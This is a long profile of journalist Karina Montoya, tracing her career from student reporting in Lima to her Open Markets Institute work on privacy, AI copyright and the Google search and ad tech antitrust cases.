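# Karina Montoya's career in business journalism and technology monopoly research

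## Who is Karina Montoya, and how did she come to the Open Markets Institute?

Karina Montoya is a Peruvian journalist who works in Washington for the Open Markets Institute, a think tank and advocacy group that campaigns against monopoly. She is program manager at its Center for Media and Digital Governance. She writes mainly about data privacy and antitrust law, the US law against monopolization and other conduct that suppresses competition. In both areas she focuses on large digital platforms, news media and artificial intelligence (AI) systems, according to the institute's staff page *Karina Montoya*. She was previously a business journalist, first in Lima and then, after a master's degree at Columbia University, in New York.

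### From Lima to Washington

Montoya earned a bachelor's degree in communications and journalism from the Pontifical Catholic University of Peru (PUCP) in 2013. The PUCP student magazine *Encuentro con personajes y relatos* (2012) includes two articles under the name Karina Montoya. She is very probably the author, since the name, journalism program and date all fit, although her later biographies do not mention the articles.

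"Lima, la sucia" ("Dirty Lima") is about industrial waste in the capital's water. Sedapal, the city's water utility, had reported that mining and other industry caused 75 percent of the pollution in the Rímac, one of the main sources of Lima's drinking water. Montoya treated this largely as a question of who pays. Factories discharge waste into the river's tributaries, which raises Sedapal's purification costs and adds to its deficit, while the polluters pay none of the extra cost. She also reported that the national water authority could fine an offender up to 36.5 million soles and close its plant, but kept no public list of offenders. The production ministry was applying the rules on environmental impact to five of the 52 industries it oversaw. The article relies heavily on Sedapal's general manager, who had an obvious interest in blaming factories for her utility's troubles, and Montoya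 quotes no factory owner in reply.

The other article is stronger reporting. Montoya and Bárbara Salas investigated gypsum quarrying by Cementos Lima in the Agua Santa wetlands, six lagoons near the coast south of Lima. In 2009 the company had told the newspaper *El Comercio* that its operations did not require draining water. The reporters compared that statement with a ministry document in which the company conceded that it could not extract the gypsum without drainage works. A company representative then confirmed that some water drained away.

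Cementos Lima also told them that it had set aside two hectares for a pilot conservation project in 2010, and that the number of birds had since risen by 150 percent. Montoya and Salas visited the wetlands with a biologist who had run the nearby Paracas National Reserve for more than ten years, and found no fenced or marked conservation area. Biologists had found one of the largest lagoons empty in 2008, but the reporters wrote that nobody had directly attributed this to the company. The article won the Premio Comunica for best investigative work.

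The only sources for Montoya's years after graduation are biographical notes, which list her employers and beats but no articles. She covered infrastructure, banking, telecommunications and technology for publications including the business newspaper *Gestión*, the business weekly *Semana Económica* and the magazine *Somos*. She spent more than three years at *Semana Económica*, according to the trade news site Talking Biz News. ProMarket's author page *Karina Montoya* also lists corporate corruption scandals among her subjects, without naming any. Banking and telecommunications tend to have a few large companies and a regulator, so she probably encountered questions about market power, but the notes don't show whether or how she wrote about them.

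She earned a master's degree in journalism, with a concentration in business and economics, in 2019. She interned on the emerging markets team at Bloomberg News in New York, where she reported on Latin American bonds and currencies. She then moved to Washington and worked as a writer and researcher for IDB Invest, the arm of the Inter-American Development Bank that finances private companies. Talking Biz News gives her title as "writer and content creator". Her work there was meant to encourage private investment, and it was her first known job with an employer whose mission was something other than publishing news.

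Montoya's next job was as a reporter and research associate at Open Markets. She was to cover media business models and various sectors of the US economy, mainly for the Center, which then had another name. The job description does not mention AI. Talking Biz News announced the hire in *Open Markets taps Guevara to cover US biz models and biz sectors*, which uses her second surname, so a search for "Montoya" may miss it. The exact date of her hiring is uncertain, but it was after her 2019 degree and no later than December 2022, when she already held the position.

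### Her employer and its position

Open Markets describes itself as a team of journalists, researchers, lawyers, economists and advocates who want to "expose and reverse the stranglehold" of corporate monopolies on the United States. Barry Lynn is its executive director. Its work extends well beyond the media. In May 2026, for example, it filed a brief in a dispute over medical devices, supporting a company that had won an antitrust verdict against Biosense Webster. That autumn, the institute's *Right of Way* called for the breakup of the robotaxi company Waymo and of Google Maps, and its *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* warned that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, could concentrate market and political power in a few companies.

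The Center is the part of Open Markets that deals with journalism and, increasingly, the technology around it. Open Markets founded it in 2019 as the Center for Journalism and Liberty. In Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Announces Dr. Courtney C. Radsch as Director* (2023), Lynn described its purpose as making sure that the news media of the United States and its democratic allies are independent and well funded. Radsch, named director in that June 2023 announcement, had worked as a journalist, led advocacy at the Committee to Protect Journalists and worked on freedom of expression at UNESCO. She also sat on the board of Tech Policy Press, which has published some of Montoya's articles on Google.

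*Fighting for fairness*, a profile of Radsch and Montoya in the trade magazine Editor and Publisher, describes the economic complaint behind the Center's work. Google could offer even local advertisers digital reach for far less than a newspaper would have to charge. Social media companies followed with new ways of dividing up audiences, and AI companies then brought further threats. Radsch told the magazine that Open Markets is "essentially a political economy think tank" that uses competition policy to build stronger democracies, and that the Center is trying to work out a sustainable business model for independent, advertising-funded journalism. The profile is friendly, and the magazine's readers are newspaper publishers, who stand to gain if the Center succeeds.

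The Center took its present name in May 2026 (Open Markets Institute, *Posts tagged may 2026*, 2026). Radsch explained the change in Open Markets Institute's *The Center for Journalism & Liberty Is Now The Center for Media…*. She said that when the Center was founded, the danger was that platform monopolies were capturing journalism's revenue and audiences, and addressing it required an understanding of media markets and digital advertising. She now sees the threat at every level of the technology, from cloud computing (the data centers that other companies rent) and AI development to satellite links. Lynn said the same corporations control the infrastructure, the advertising markets and more and more of the AI systems, so the future of journalism "cannot be separated from the future of digital governance".

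The Center's demands have widened in the same way. Besides antitrust enforcement, it wants licensing of the material used to train AI, rules on how platforms treat the businesses that depend on them, and interoperability, which means that competing services must be able to work with one another. It has proposed that governments treat critical cloud infrastructure as a public utility, with a duty to serve all customers without discrimination. It also lobbies abroad. It has made submissions to the European Commission calling for AI training to require consent, and it joined a coalition letter urging Australia not to exempt AI companies from copyright obligations when they train their models.

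In the Open Markets Institute's *About*, the Center describes its methods as "research, convening, and advocacy" and lists offices in Washington, Brussels and California. It says institutional funders pay for the work and names one, the "John & Catherine Knight Foundation". That name seems to combine the names of two separate American foundations, Knight and MacArthur, so it is unclear which one the Center means.

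Montoya reports and analyzes for an organization with a declared position. Open Markets' own summary of the *Editor and Publisher* profile describes her and Radsch as "advocating for fairer treatment of journalism". Its index of her work, *Posts tagged Karina Montoya*, mixes her articles for outside publications with the Center's formal letter urging the Department of Justice to break Google's search monopoly. Her signed articles show what she herself was prepared to argue, while the letter, sent in the Center's name, shows the policy of her workplace. Both take the same position on Google. Her employer's position does not make her facts wrong, and readers can check them against court records, but they should not expect her to weigh the case for leaving a large company whole as a neutral court reporter might.

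Her title changed during her time at Open Markets. By late 2024 the institute was calling her a senior reporter. Her author pages at ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, and at Common Dreams, a progressive news site, list her as "senior reporter and policy analyst". A policy analyst, unlike a reporter, recommends what governments should do. Tech Policy Press' author page *Karina Montoya* lists her as program manager at the renamed Center, but Open Markets still called her a "senior reporter" in a 2026 notice of an article about Google.

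Montoya's newer title brought duties that newspapers usually keep away from their reporters. She makes sure the Center's research projects get done, supports its fundraising, and leads its communications and event strategy. She still researches and reports, so she writes about a company's market power while helping to raise money for, and publicize, a campaign against it. That would be a conflict of interest at a newspaper, but it is an ordinary division of labor in a small advocacy team. Her job is therefore less like a newspaper reporter's than the word "reporter" suggests.

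### Antitrust law and its two kinds of remedy

Much of what Montoya has written since joining Open Markets concerns American antitrust law and a choice that judges face in applying it. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, forbids a company to *monopolize*, but not to be large or even to be a monopoly. Courts find a violation only if the company holds monopoly power in a definable market, which means roughly that it can raise prices or shut out competitors without losing much business. The company must also have gained or kept that power by excluding rivals, rather than through a better product, sharper management or luck. Other provisions cover agreements between companies that restrain trade, and mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission, the states and injured private parties can all bring cases.

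If the company loses, the judge must decide on a remedy, often after a second round of hearings. A *structural remedy* changes what the company owns, usually by forcing it to sell one of its businesses (a divestiture). A *behavioral remedy* requires or prohibits certain conduct without changing ownership.

Suppose one firm owns the only printing press in a region and one of the newspapers printed on it. A court finds that the firm has used the press to cripple the other papers. A behavioral order might require the firm to print every paper at the same price and on the same schedule, while a structural order would make it sell the press. Under the behavioral order, the firm still gains whenever a rival paper arrives late, so it has a motive to look for ways around the rule, and someone has to watch it for years. Selling the press removes that motive, but a sale is hard to undo if it turns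 out badly, and it may destroy real savings from running the two businesses together. The judge also needs some confidence that the joint ownership caused the damage.

American antitrust cases have not always ended in breakups. AT&T settled the government's case against it in 1982 by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies. In June 2000, a federal judge ordered Microsoft to split in two for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. A year later, an appeals court upheld the core of the finding against Microsoft but threw out the breakup order, and the case ended with rules on the company's conduct.

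Montoya prefers structural remedies, at least for Google. Her 2026 article is about Google's ad tech, the software that websites use to sell advertising space and advertisers use to buy it. According to Open Markets' notice of the article, she thinks the behavioral remedies in the ad tech case give publishers and competitors some new protections but fall short of the breakup she considers necessary.

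## How did AI enter her reporting?

Montoya came to AI through her existing coverage of how companies use the data they collect about people and how news publishers earn money. In December 2022, her biography on Nieman Lab, Harvard's site about the future of journalism, listed privacy and media policy as her specialties. By mid-2025, her ProMarket author page also listed AI.

### Privacy and shopping data

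Many of her early pieces for the Open Markets Institute were interviews and short articles about personal data. She interviewed a privacy activist about children online and a British legal scholar who was suing Facebook over its market dominance, and she wrote about the data that school-issued devices share.

She made a fuller argument with Daniel Hanley, a senior legal analyst at Open Markets, in *Privacy Protections Through Antitrust Enforcement* (2022). They noted that the United States has no general privacy statute, only narrow federal laws, a growing number of state laws, and the power of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to stop unfair or deceptive practices. For most people, protection amounts to terms of service that they can't negotiate and can barely understand. Hanley and Montoya wanted Congress to pass a comprehensive law, but argued that antitrust enforcement could provide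 a baseline in the meantime.

Their reasoning depends on treating privacy as part of a product's quality. Most search engines and social networks charge users nothing, so a monopolist can exploit them by collecting more data rather than by raising prices. The data also helps protect the monopoly, because a company that knows more about its users can sell advertisers better predictions about them and can deny data to competitors. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, approved cutting off the video app Vine's access to some Facebook data when Vine began to look like a rival.

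Hanley and Montoya thought stronger enforcement would bring in competitors, some of which might attract customers by collecting less data. Enforcers could also challenge mergers that combine large stores of data, tactics that shut out rivals, and false statements about how a company uses personal information. A judge could order a company that lost in court to divide its data along with its business.

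Their main example was WhatsApp, which offered strong privacy protections until Facebook bought it and, they wrote, weakened them. They took this account from the FTC's complaint against Facebook, so they relied on one side's allegations. In November 2025, a federal judge ruled against the FTC in that case because it had not proved that the company, by then called Meta, currently held a monopoly.

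Hanley and Montoya acknowledged that many antitrust scholars were skeptical. Some saw privacy as a preference that varies with the situation, or thought antitrust law should deal mainly with prices and collusion. Others complained that nobody had produced a workable framework. Hanley and Montoya answer the objection about prices well, since merger reviews already consider quality and innovation. But they conceded that it would be hard to prove a violation mainly by showing a loss of privacy.

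*Limits of Antitrust Privacy Protection* (2021) raises the harder problem that breaking up a company that abuses personal data may produce several smaller companies that also abuse it, none dominant enough for antitrust law to reach. Competition might or might not reward the one with the best privacy. Hanley and Montoya themselves described a "race to the bottom" in which privacy-friendly products lost to competitors that collected more data. They blamed weak enforcement, but did not show that stronger enforcement would reverse the trend.

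Montoya was also writing about retail media, the advertising businesses that retailers run using records of what their customers buy. In November 2022, she presented it in Open Markets' newsletter, *The Corner Newsletter*, as one reason the supermarket chain Kroger wanted to buy its rival Albertsons. She developed the argument the following June in Washington Monthly's *The New Gold Rush in Advertising Is Your Shopping List* (2023).

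In her example, Kroger uses loyalty card data to identify shoppers who buy dog toys but not a particular brand of dog food. Kroger can show the brand's advertisements to only those shoppers on the streaming service Roku, and then check whether they bought the food. Supermarkets make an average margin of about 2 percent on groceries, while the Boston Consulting Group put margins on selling access to customer data at up to 90 percent. A merged Kroger and Albertsons would have had shopping data from 85 million households.

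She thought this was bad for newspapers because they had traditionally sold advertisers a guess about their readers, such as that someone who reads the gardening pages may well want to buy a spade. A retailer already knows who bought one and can reach that person on almost any website, so advertisers care less which publication that person is reading. Google and Facebook had begun to separate audiences from publications in this way, and Montoya expected retailers to take it further.

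She also noticed that privacy rules could help the retailers. Laws in Europe and California let people refuse the sale of their data to third parties, which is a problem for Google and for publishers that depend on such data. Retailers use data from their own customers, who accepted the terms when they joined the loyalty program. Montoya asked the pharmacy chain CVS for its records on her and found that they listed her ethnicity, income level, interest in weight loss and a year of purchases.

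At a minimum, she wanted clearer disclosure and FTC action against unfair uses of shopping data. She also wanted Congress to adopt a rule that retailers should not be media organizations. The article makes a better case for the first two proposals than for the rule. It shows that Amazon's advertising revenue grew from an estimated $1.4 billion in 2016 to $38 billion in 2022, more than the global newspaper industry's revenue by one agency's count. It does not show how much of that money would otherwise have gone to newspapers. A court later stopped the Kroger merger with a preliminary injunction, according to *Lessons Learned from the Kroger Albertsons Merger Case*. The central issue was competition between grocery stores, so the ruling did not settle whether she was right about the data.

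### Two predictions about journalism

Nieman Lab publishes predictions for the coming year every December. In her first prediction, *More reporters on the antitrust beat*, Montoya (2022) expected more newsrooms to cover competition law. She pointed to recent hires at Bloomberg, Politico and other outlets, and to the cases against Google moving toward trial. She admitted the beat had intimidated her when she joined Open Markets.

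She also presented the profession's "future financial independence" as a reason for journalists to learn about antitrust enforcement. Google and Facebook had captured most of the money in digital advertising, she wrote, so enforcement could help make journalism financially sustainable. She did not discuss the awkward fact that a newspaper covering Google's trial may profit if Google loses.

Montoya was still focused on search and advertising, and her prediction does not mention AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks earlier, and Nieman Lab's list of that year's predictions shows that several other contributors wrote about chatbots or automated news.

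Two years later, in December 2024, Montoya revisited her forecast in *Antitrust and AI news converge and get local* and judged that the beat had been busy. Google had faced three monopoly trials, and Kroger and Albertsons had faced three over their merger. The trials are good evidence of more antitrust news, but they don't show how many more reporters were covering it.

This time AI was central. She expected journalists to start treating AI's harms as competition issues, and mentioned that the judge in the Google search case would consider AI when choosing remedies. She also expected the incoming Trump administration to cancel federal orders on competition and AI, and hoped reporters would turn to states and cities. Reporters could investigate the tax breaks states give data centers, and the centers' power and water use. They could also look at the low pay and surveillance of people who label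 data for AI training, some of whom work in the United States.

The most developed part of the article is about publishers that sell their work to AI companies. She wrote that such deals may sound good, but "who gives what and under what conditions depends on bargaining power." She asked whether a deal might limit journalists' use of other companies' AI tools or affect how they reported on the company paying their employer, and how much of the money would reach journalists. Local outlets might have something valuable to sell, because AI companies want current information they can't find elsewhere, but she was unsure those outlets could profit without giving up editorial independence.

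Axios' *AI copyright report sparks new fight* (2025) discloses some of the terms of one agreement. OpenAI can use part of the news site's archive, and it helps fund Axios' expansion into four cities and supplies AI tools. Axios says it keeps its editorial independence. The deal pays for local news, but the money goes to a national company opening local editions, and a small-town paper would probably have less to bargain with.

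Montoya observed that newer companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity, which were facing copyright suits, wanted deals, while it was "almost impossible" to negotiate with Google, Meta or Amazon. Amazon soon became an exception when it agreed in May 2025 to pay *The New York Times* for its content. Her broader argument holds up better. A publisher's bargaining power depends heavily on copyright law, because an AI company that can legally copy an article for free has little reason to pay for it.

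### The firing of Shira Perlmutter

That legal question was the background to Montoya's May 2025 article. Her employer, the Open Markets Institute, had been working on it since at least 2023, when its *Open Markets Submits Public Comment on Artificial Intelligence & Copyright* announced a submission to the US Copyright Office, arguing that copyright would help keep journalism and the creative industries viable. Montoya did not sign the announcement.

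AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text, images and other material, much of it under copyright. Their main defense is fair use, a US copyright doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. They are more likely to excuse a *transformative* use, one with a new purpose or character, than a copy that substitutes for the original.

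On May 9, 2025, the Copyright Office released a report on how this doctrine applies to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Montoya called the report a draft, but the Office called it a "pre-publication version" and expected no substantive changes to its analysis, according to Price (2025), in *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Prepublication Version of Report*. The next day, the Trump administration fired Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office.

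In *Journalists and Artists Lose Out to AI Corporations*, Montoya described the firing as a new chapter in the fight over training AI on other people's work without consent or payment. She noted that some observers suspected Elon Musk, who was close to Trump and owned an AI company, and cited reports that Google and Meta had paid lobbyists to campaign against Perlmutter while the Office was preparing its report.

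The lobbying and the timing make a connection plausible, but they don't prove one. The administration did not comment directly on the report, and it had fired Perlmutter's superior, the Librarian of Congress, the day before the report came out, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025). The administration may therefore have wanted control of the whole library. Montoya stopped short of saying that the companies had caused the dismissal. Open Markets was less careful in its introduction to her article, writing that the firing "reflects Big Tech's campaign to undermine copyright safeguards".

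Her account of the report is accurate but selective. She explained that the Office looked first at what a model was for. Training a model on books to remove harmful content is very different from training it to produce similar books. The Office also warned that AI could flood the market with imitations of an author's style, and that unlicensed training could deprive creators of the chance to sell licenses. But she left out its view that training a large general-purpose model "will often be transformative", which helps the AI companies. The Office did conclude that some commercial training went beyond fair use, especially when a company had obtained the works illegally and its product competed with them.

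Montoya particularly objected to opt-out schemes, under which a company may use a work unless the owner tells it not to. These schemes make creators responsible for finding out who is using their work. She argued that they also come too late, because a company that stops collecting someone's work can keep using what it already has. The U.S. Copyright Office agrees with her on the principle, calling a duty to opt out inconsistent with the basic rule of consent in *Copyright Office Part 3 Generative AI Training Pre-Publication Version 2025* (2025).

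Her objection also recalls her earlier work on privacy. She described opt-outs as letting companies collect user data first and ask permission later, then applied the same criticism to books and articles. In both cases, she thought, a company was taking something valuable from people who had little chance to refuse.

The AI companies reply that their models learn from published work much as a student does, and that fair use therefore protects the training. They also say that compulsory payment would slow innovation. OpenAI has also asked the government to secure a right to train on copyrighted material so that the United States can keep its lead over China. Montoya summarized the argument about innovation, putting "innovation" in quotation marks, but did not really answer it.

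She was fairer to the objection that large corporations have used copyright to strengthen their market power. She acknowledged that in recent decades the law had often benefited dominant entertainment companies rather than the people who made the original works. This is a serious problem for her position, because if an AI company has to pay a publisher that owns all its writers' work, the writers may get nothing. Montoya had asked in her 2024 prediction how the money from such deals would reach journalists, but in the Perlmutter article she only called for a framework that serves creators.

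Her article ends by claiming that large technology companies are building "data monopolies" in AI. She did not define the market or give any company's share of it. The word "monopoly" fits private user data better than it fits published work. Google may have exclusive control of its users' search histories, but many companies can copy the same news article from the web. She wrote that some of the large companies' AI rivals were also claiming fair use. Expensive licenses could also favor the companies that can most easily afford them. The Open Markets Institute has since argued in a legal brief that the large companies gain an unfair advantage by breaking copyright law while some competitors obey it.

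Perlmutter challenged her dismissal. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court allowed her to stay in the job, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026). Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* reports that the administration has since urged an appeals court to let it remove her while the case proceeds.

### What the courts have said about AI training

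Montoya's article mentioned one court ruling in favor of copyright owners. ROSS Intelligence, a legal technology company, had used case summaries from Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters, to train a competing search tool. A federal judge rejected ROSS's fair use defense in February 2025. Montoya called the ruling a "potentially important precedent" for cases about generative AI.

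"Potentially" was the right word, but she could have told her readers that the ROSS tool was not generative. It found existing court opinions and did not write new text. The judge expressly limited his ruling to non-generative AI, leaving the larger question about generative AI open. The ruling is most useful to a copyright owner whose work a direct competitor has copied.

In June 2025, a month after Montoya's article, two California decisions went the other way. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models was fair use, and Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case. But the judges disagreed about whether a flood of AI-generated books could count as harm to the market for the originals. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria thought the argument could often win and that such copying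 would often be illegal, but the authors suing Meta had not given him the evidence.

Chhabria's reasoning is close to the warning about imitations that Montoya had taken from the Copyright Office. It also mattered where a company got its copies. Alsup did not excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated books, and the company settled authors' claims over them for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026. But the courts have not accepted the general rule of consent that Montoya wants.

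### Her older subjects

Montoya has continued to write about the subjects she covered before AI. In *The Global Benefits of Reining in Live Nation-Ticketmaster's Power*, published in July 2024, she and Hanley supported the government's attempt to break up the concert promoter Live Nation and its ticketing subsidiary. They argued that Live Nation's exclusive contracts with venues and artists, a kind of conduct antitrust lawyers have debated for a century, raised fees for fans and squeezed out smaller promoters.

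*Let Them Use AdTech*, Montoya's February 2025 article on Amazon, opens with the company's recent announcement of $100 billion in spending, most of it for AI. The article is mainly about a new service that lets other retailers sell advertisements using Amazon's software. Montoya feared that the service would give Amazon a detailed view of its competitors' businesses. Amazon said that its advertising and retail divisions would have no access to the data, and several retailers testing the service were optimistic. Much of her case against the service comes from one newsletter publisher, Paul Drecksler, who thought retailers were joining because they were "too scared to stay away".

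She returned to media mergers in December 2025, when Netflix was trying to buy the studios and streaming business of Warner Bros. Discovery. In the Open Markets Institute's *Consolidating Streaming Under Netflix Is Bad for Everyone*, she urged antitrust officials to block the deal because it would leave fewer people deciding which stories to produce. She cited as precedent the government's mid-20th-century action against film studios that controlled movie theaters. Netflix later dropped its bid, which cleared the way for a rival offer from Paramount.

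The following month, in *YouTube TV's Willingness to Block Fox and Disney Underscores Google's Growing Threat*, Montoya wrote about a fee dispute in which YouTube TV, Google's paid television service with about 10 million subscribers, stopped carrying Disney's channels for 15 days. She argued that Google could afford the fight much better than Disney and that, unlike cable companies, it had no legal duty to negotiate. Disney stood to lose more than $2 billion a year without YouTube TV, she wrote, while Google's total revenue in 2024 was $350 billion. At that annual rate of loss, the 15-day blackout would have cost Disney only roughly $80 million, but the annual figure shows what Disney risked by holding out and why Google was in the stronger position.

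## What has she argued in the Google cases, and what did the courts decide?

Montoya covered the trials in both of the US government's monopoly cases against Google, one over internet search and the other over ad tech. Judges found that Google had broken the law in both. In each case, the government then asked the judge to make Google sell part of its business. Montoya argued for the sale both times, but the judges refused to order it.

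### The search case and Chrome

The search case went to trial in Washington in the autumn of 2023. That December, in *The Google Trial's Dangerous Secrecy*, published by Project Syndicate, Montoya warned that Google had succeeded in limiting public access to the proceedings and that this threatened press freedom. The problem came up again two years later, when the court in the ad tech case admitted Google's internal analysis of a breakup as evidence but kept it sealed.

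Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads sold alongside search results. (Montoya later dated the ruling to the autumn.) Google had paid Apple, Mozilla and others to make its search engine the default in their browsers, and had required makers of Android phones to install it. These arrangements left competitors little chance of putting their own search engines where most people begin a search.

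In a mid-2025 article for ProMarket, Montoya argued that Google should have to sell its browser, Chrome, though she acknowledged that Chrome was not at the center of these practices. Android runs on about 40 percent of US smartphones, and Google made manufacturers install Chrome on them and stop users from removing it. Google reached nearly all the other phones by paying Apple $18 billion a year. It also made growing payments to Mozilla, whose Firefox browser had only 1 percent of the mobile market and 7 percent of the desktop market. Montoya took the payments as evidence that Google had to control browsers to dominate search. An order that dealt only with the payments would have left Google in control of the default on its own browser, which accounted for about a fifth of US searches.

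Google replied that Chrome was irrelevant to the case and so entangled with its other products that nobody else could run it. It warned that a sale would damage users' privacy and security. Montoya answered that Google had run a search engine for a decade before it launched Chrome in 2008, and that the first version relied on a browser engine built by Apple. She thought the entanglement showed that Google had chosen to lock its products together. She also pointed out that Google could sell complicated businesses when it wanted to. It had sold Motorola's home division in 2012, and hundreds of engineers had moved to the buyer.

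She was less convincing on security. Her evidence was that Chrome collects a lot of personal data and that Google had settled a lawsuit over its "incognito" mode by agreeing to delete the data of 136 million users. That is a good reason to doubt Google's concern for privacy, but security also includes finding flaws in the browser and blocking malicious websites, and she did not show that a new owner would do this as well as Google.

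On innovation, Montoya cited the breakup of AT&T, which she credited with encouraging a wider range of patents and the growth of mobile phones. Google's chief executive had said the government's remedies would "kill" the company. Montoya replied that selling Chrome would change how Google competed but not stop it from competing.

Chrome's new owner would have to pay the browser's engineers. Under the government's plan, it could keep Google as the default search engine but could not accept payment from Google for doing so. Montoya said the owner would need a "viable model", whether for profit or not, but did not explain what it might be.

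### From search to AI

Montoya's clearest argument linking antitrust law to AI is in *Justice Department’s Proposed Remedies for Breaking Google’s Monopoly Over Online Search*, a short Open Markets Institute statement she made before the hearings on remedies. She argued that antitrust enforcers must stop a monopolist's current abuses and, where possible, prevent future ones. Because AI systems were expected to power Google's search products, she said the remedies also had to stop Google from monopolizing those systems, or it might replace one monopoly with another.

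She then turned to the advantages that Google could carry from search into AI. One was its distribution deals, which used Chrome, Android and its app store to bring people to its search engine. Another was its data, including its index, the vast record of web content that a search engine depends on. Montoya supported a proposal to make Google open its index and related data to other companies on equal terms.

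She expected Google to object that sharing the data would violate users' privacy. The Justice Department answered that Google should not use or keep any data that it could not share for privacy reasons. Montoya claimed that this rule "alone can break Google's dominance over data". The rule would discourage Google from using privacy as an excuse, but Google could comply by deleting the data, which would weaken Google without giving its competitors anything.

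Her argument requires a judge to predict how the new AI market will develop and to write rules for it in advance, but it does not depend on Google already having a monopoly in AI, which nobody had proved.

In March 2025, the government revised its proposals. Montoya reported in *A Brand New Internet* that it had dropped a proposed ban on Google's AI investments and instead wanted Google to give notice before investing in AI or search companies, including through partnerships. Federal law already requires notice of many large mergers, but an FTC investigation had found that technology companies made many acquisitions without having to report them. Montoya thought the compromise might also help in court, because it weakened Google's claim that the government mainly wanted to harm the company. According to the Open Markets Institute's summary of another of her articles, she wanted public oversight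 of these investments to keep Google from becoming more entrenched. In its own letter to the department, the Center also asked for action on AI risks and a breakup of the search monopoly.

The March proposals would have helped publishers too. They would have barred Google from making exclusive deals for content, and Montoya gave its agreement with Reddit as an example of a deal that locked in data. They would also have let publishers refuse to let Google use their work in AI and still appear in its search results. She welcomed this, although it was an opt-out, the kind of arrangement she criticized two months later in her article on Shira Perlmutter. This opt-out at least addressed the threat of disappearing from Google, which makes other opt-outs hard for most publishers to use.

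### What Judge Mehta ordered

On September 2, 2025, Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome or Android. He thought a court should first consider less severe remedies, and he found that lawful conduct had also played an important part in Google's success. He doubted that anyone could separate Chrome from Google without making the product worse.

Mehta did accept that ending Google's exclusive contracts would not be enough alone, according to the California Lawyers Association's *Antitrust and Consumer Protection*. He limited Google's distribution agreements to one year, so that competitors could regularly bid for them, and ordered Google to share some of its search data and results. The remedies were to last six years. Google had wanted three and the government ten, the trade publication Digiday reported. Mehta set out the terms that December in the US District Court for the District of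 Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025).

AI affected the ruling in two ways. Mehta extended the remedies to Google's generative AI products because he did not want Google to use its dominance in search to dominate generative AI, which was close to Montoya's argument. But he also let Google keep paying to be the default search engine, partly because he expected AI companies to put pressure on Google in search and partly because the companies receiving the payments would suffer without them.

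*Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*, a Knight-Georgetown Institute commentary in Tech Policy Press, explains why the data might not help competitors much. Google had to hand over a list of the web pages in its index, but only once, and without its measures of the pages' popularity and quality. Most of the expense comes from deciding which pages to visit and revisiting them, so a single list soon loses value.

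Competitors could also get data on what people searched for and clicked on. Google collects as much of this data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing does in 17 years. However, Mehta required Google to provide it only a few times. He also left out the data that Google uses to train the AI models in its search engine, which is hard to reconcile with his concern about AI.

Some antitrust specialists agreed with Judge Amit Mehta's decision not to make Google sell Chrome. ProMarket's *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025) supported that decision and called his ruling careful and thoughtful, but criticized the scope of his ban on Google's illegal conduct. Montoya wrote that he had sided mostly with Google.

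Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding, arguing that it competed on the merits. The two sides jointly asked for oral arguments as early as December 9, 2026, as Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports.

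### How Google sells one ad

The ad tech case concerns the ads on ordinary websites. Suppose someone opens a gardening article on a local newspaper's site, and the page has space for one ad. The newspaper uses an *ad server*, such as Google's DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), to decide which ad goes there. Unless the newspaper has already sold the space directly, DFP looks for bids from *ad exchanges*, which run auctions among advertisers. Google also owns an ad exchange, AdX.

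If AdX's best bid is $4 per thousand views and another exchange's is $4.20, the newspaper wants DFP to take the higher bid. But Google is "both the decision engine and a bidder", as the trade publication AdExchanger put it. It earns an exchange fee only if AdX wins, so it has a reason to design DFP in AdX's favor. A practice called Last Look let AdX see the best competing bid before making its own. AdX could then win with $4.21, even if its advertiser would otherwise have offered $5.

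A newspaper could not easily avoid this by choosing another ad server, because AdX offered real-time bids only to publishers that used DFP. AdX was also the newspaper's main route to the many advertisers who bought through AdWords, Google's popular buying tool. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in Virginia that Google had illegally tied AdX and DFP together and monopolized the markets for both. She rejected a third claim, about the networks that advertisers use.

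### The case for a breakup

The government wanted Google to sell AdX. It also wanted Google to open-source the part of DFP that picks the winning bid, so that others could inspect and run it, and possibly to sell the rest of DFP later.

Before the remedies hearings opened in September 2025, Montoya described in *DOJ vs Google* what she thought was at stake for newspapers. Google's ad tech revenue had doubled in a decade to $30 billion. American news publishers' print advertising revenue had fallen from $12 billion in 2017 to $5 billion in 2024, while their digital advertising revenue had stayed at about $5 billion. These figures show little about how much of the damage ad tech caused. Google's revenue from search and YouTube had grown much faster, to $234 billion by her own figures, and many advertisers had probably bought ads there instead of on news sites.

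After the two weeks of testimony, Montoya argued in *Google Ad Tech* that a breakup was feasible and necessary. Her argument that it was feasible relied on Goranka Bjedov, a former Google engineer who had described the technical steps and how long they would take. Montoya wrote that Google had reached the same conclusion in a sealed internal analysis.

The case for necessity came mainly from Stephanie Layser, a former News Corp executive who now works for Amazon's cloud business. She told Brinkema that if Google kept control of the algorithms and the transaction records, it would find new ways to favor itself that nobody could detect. This is a serious objection to behavioral remedies, because a rule against favoring AdX does little good if outsiders can't tell when Google has broken it.

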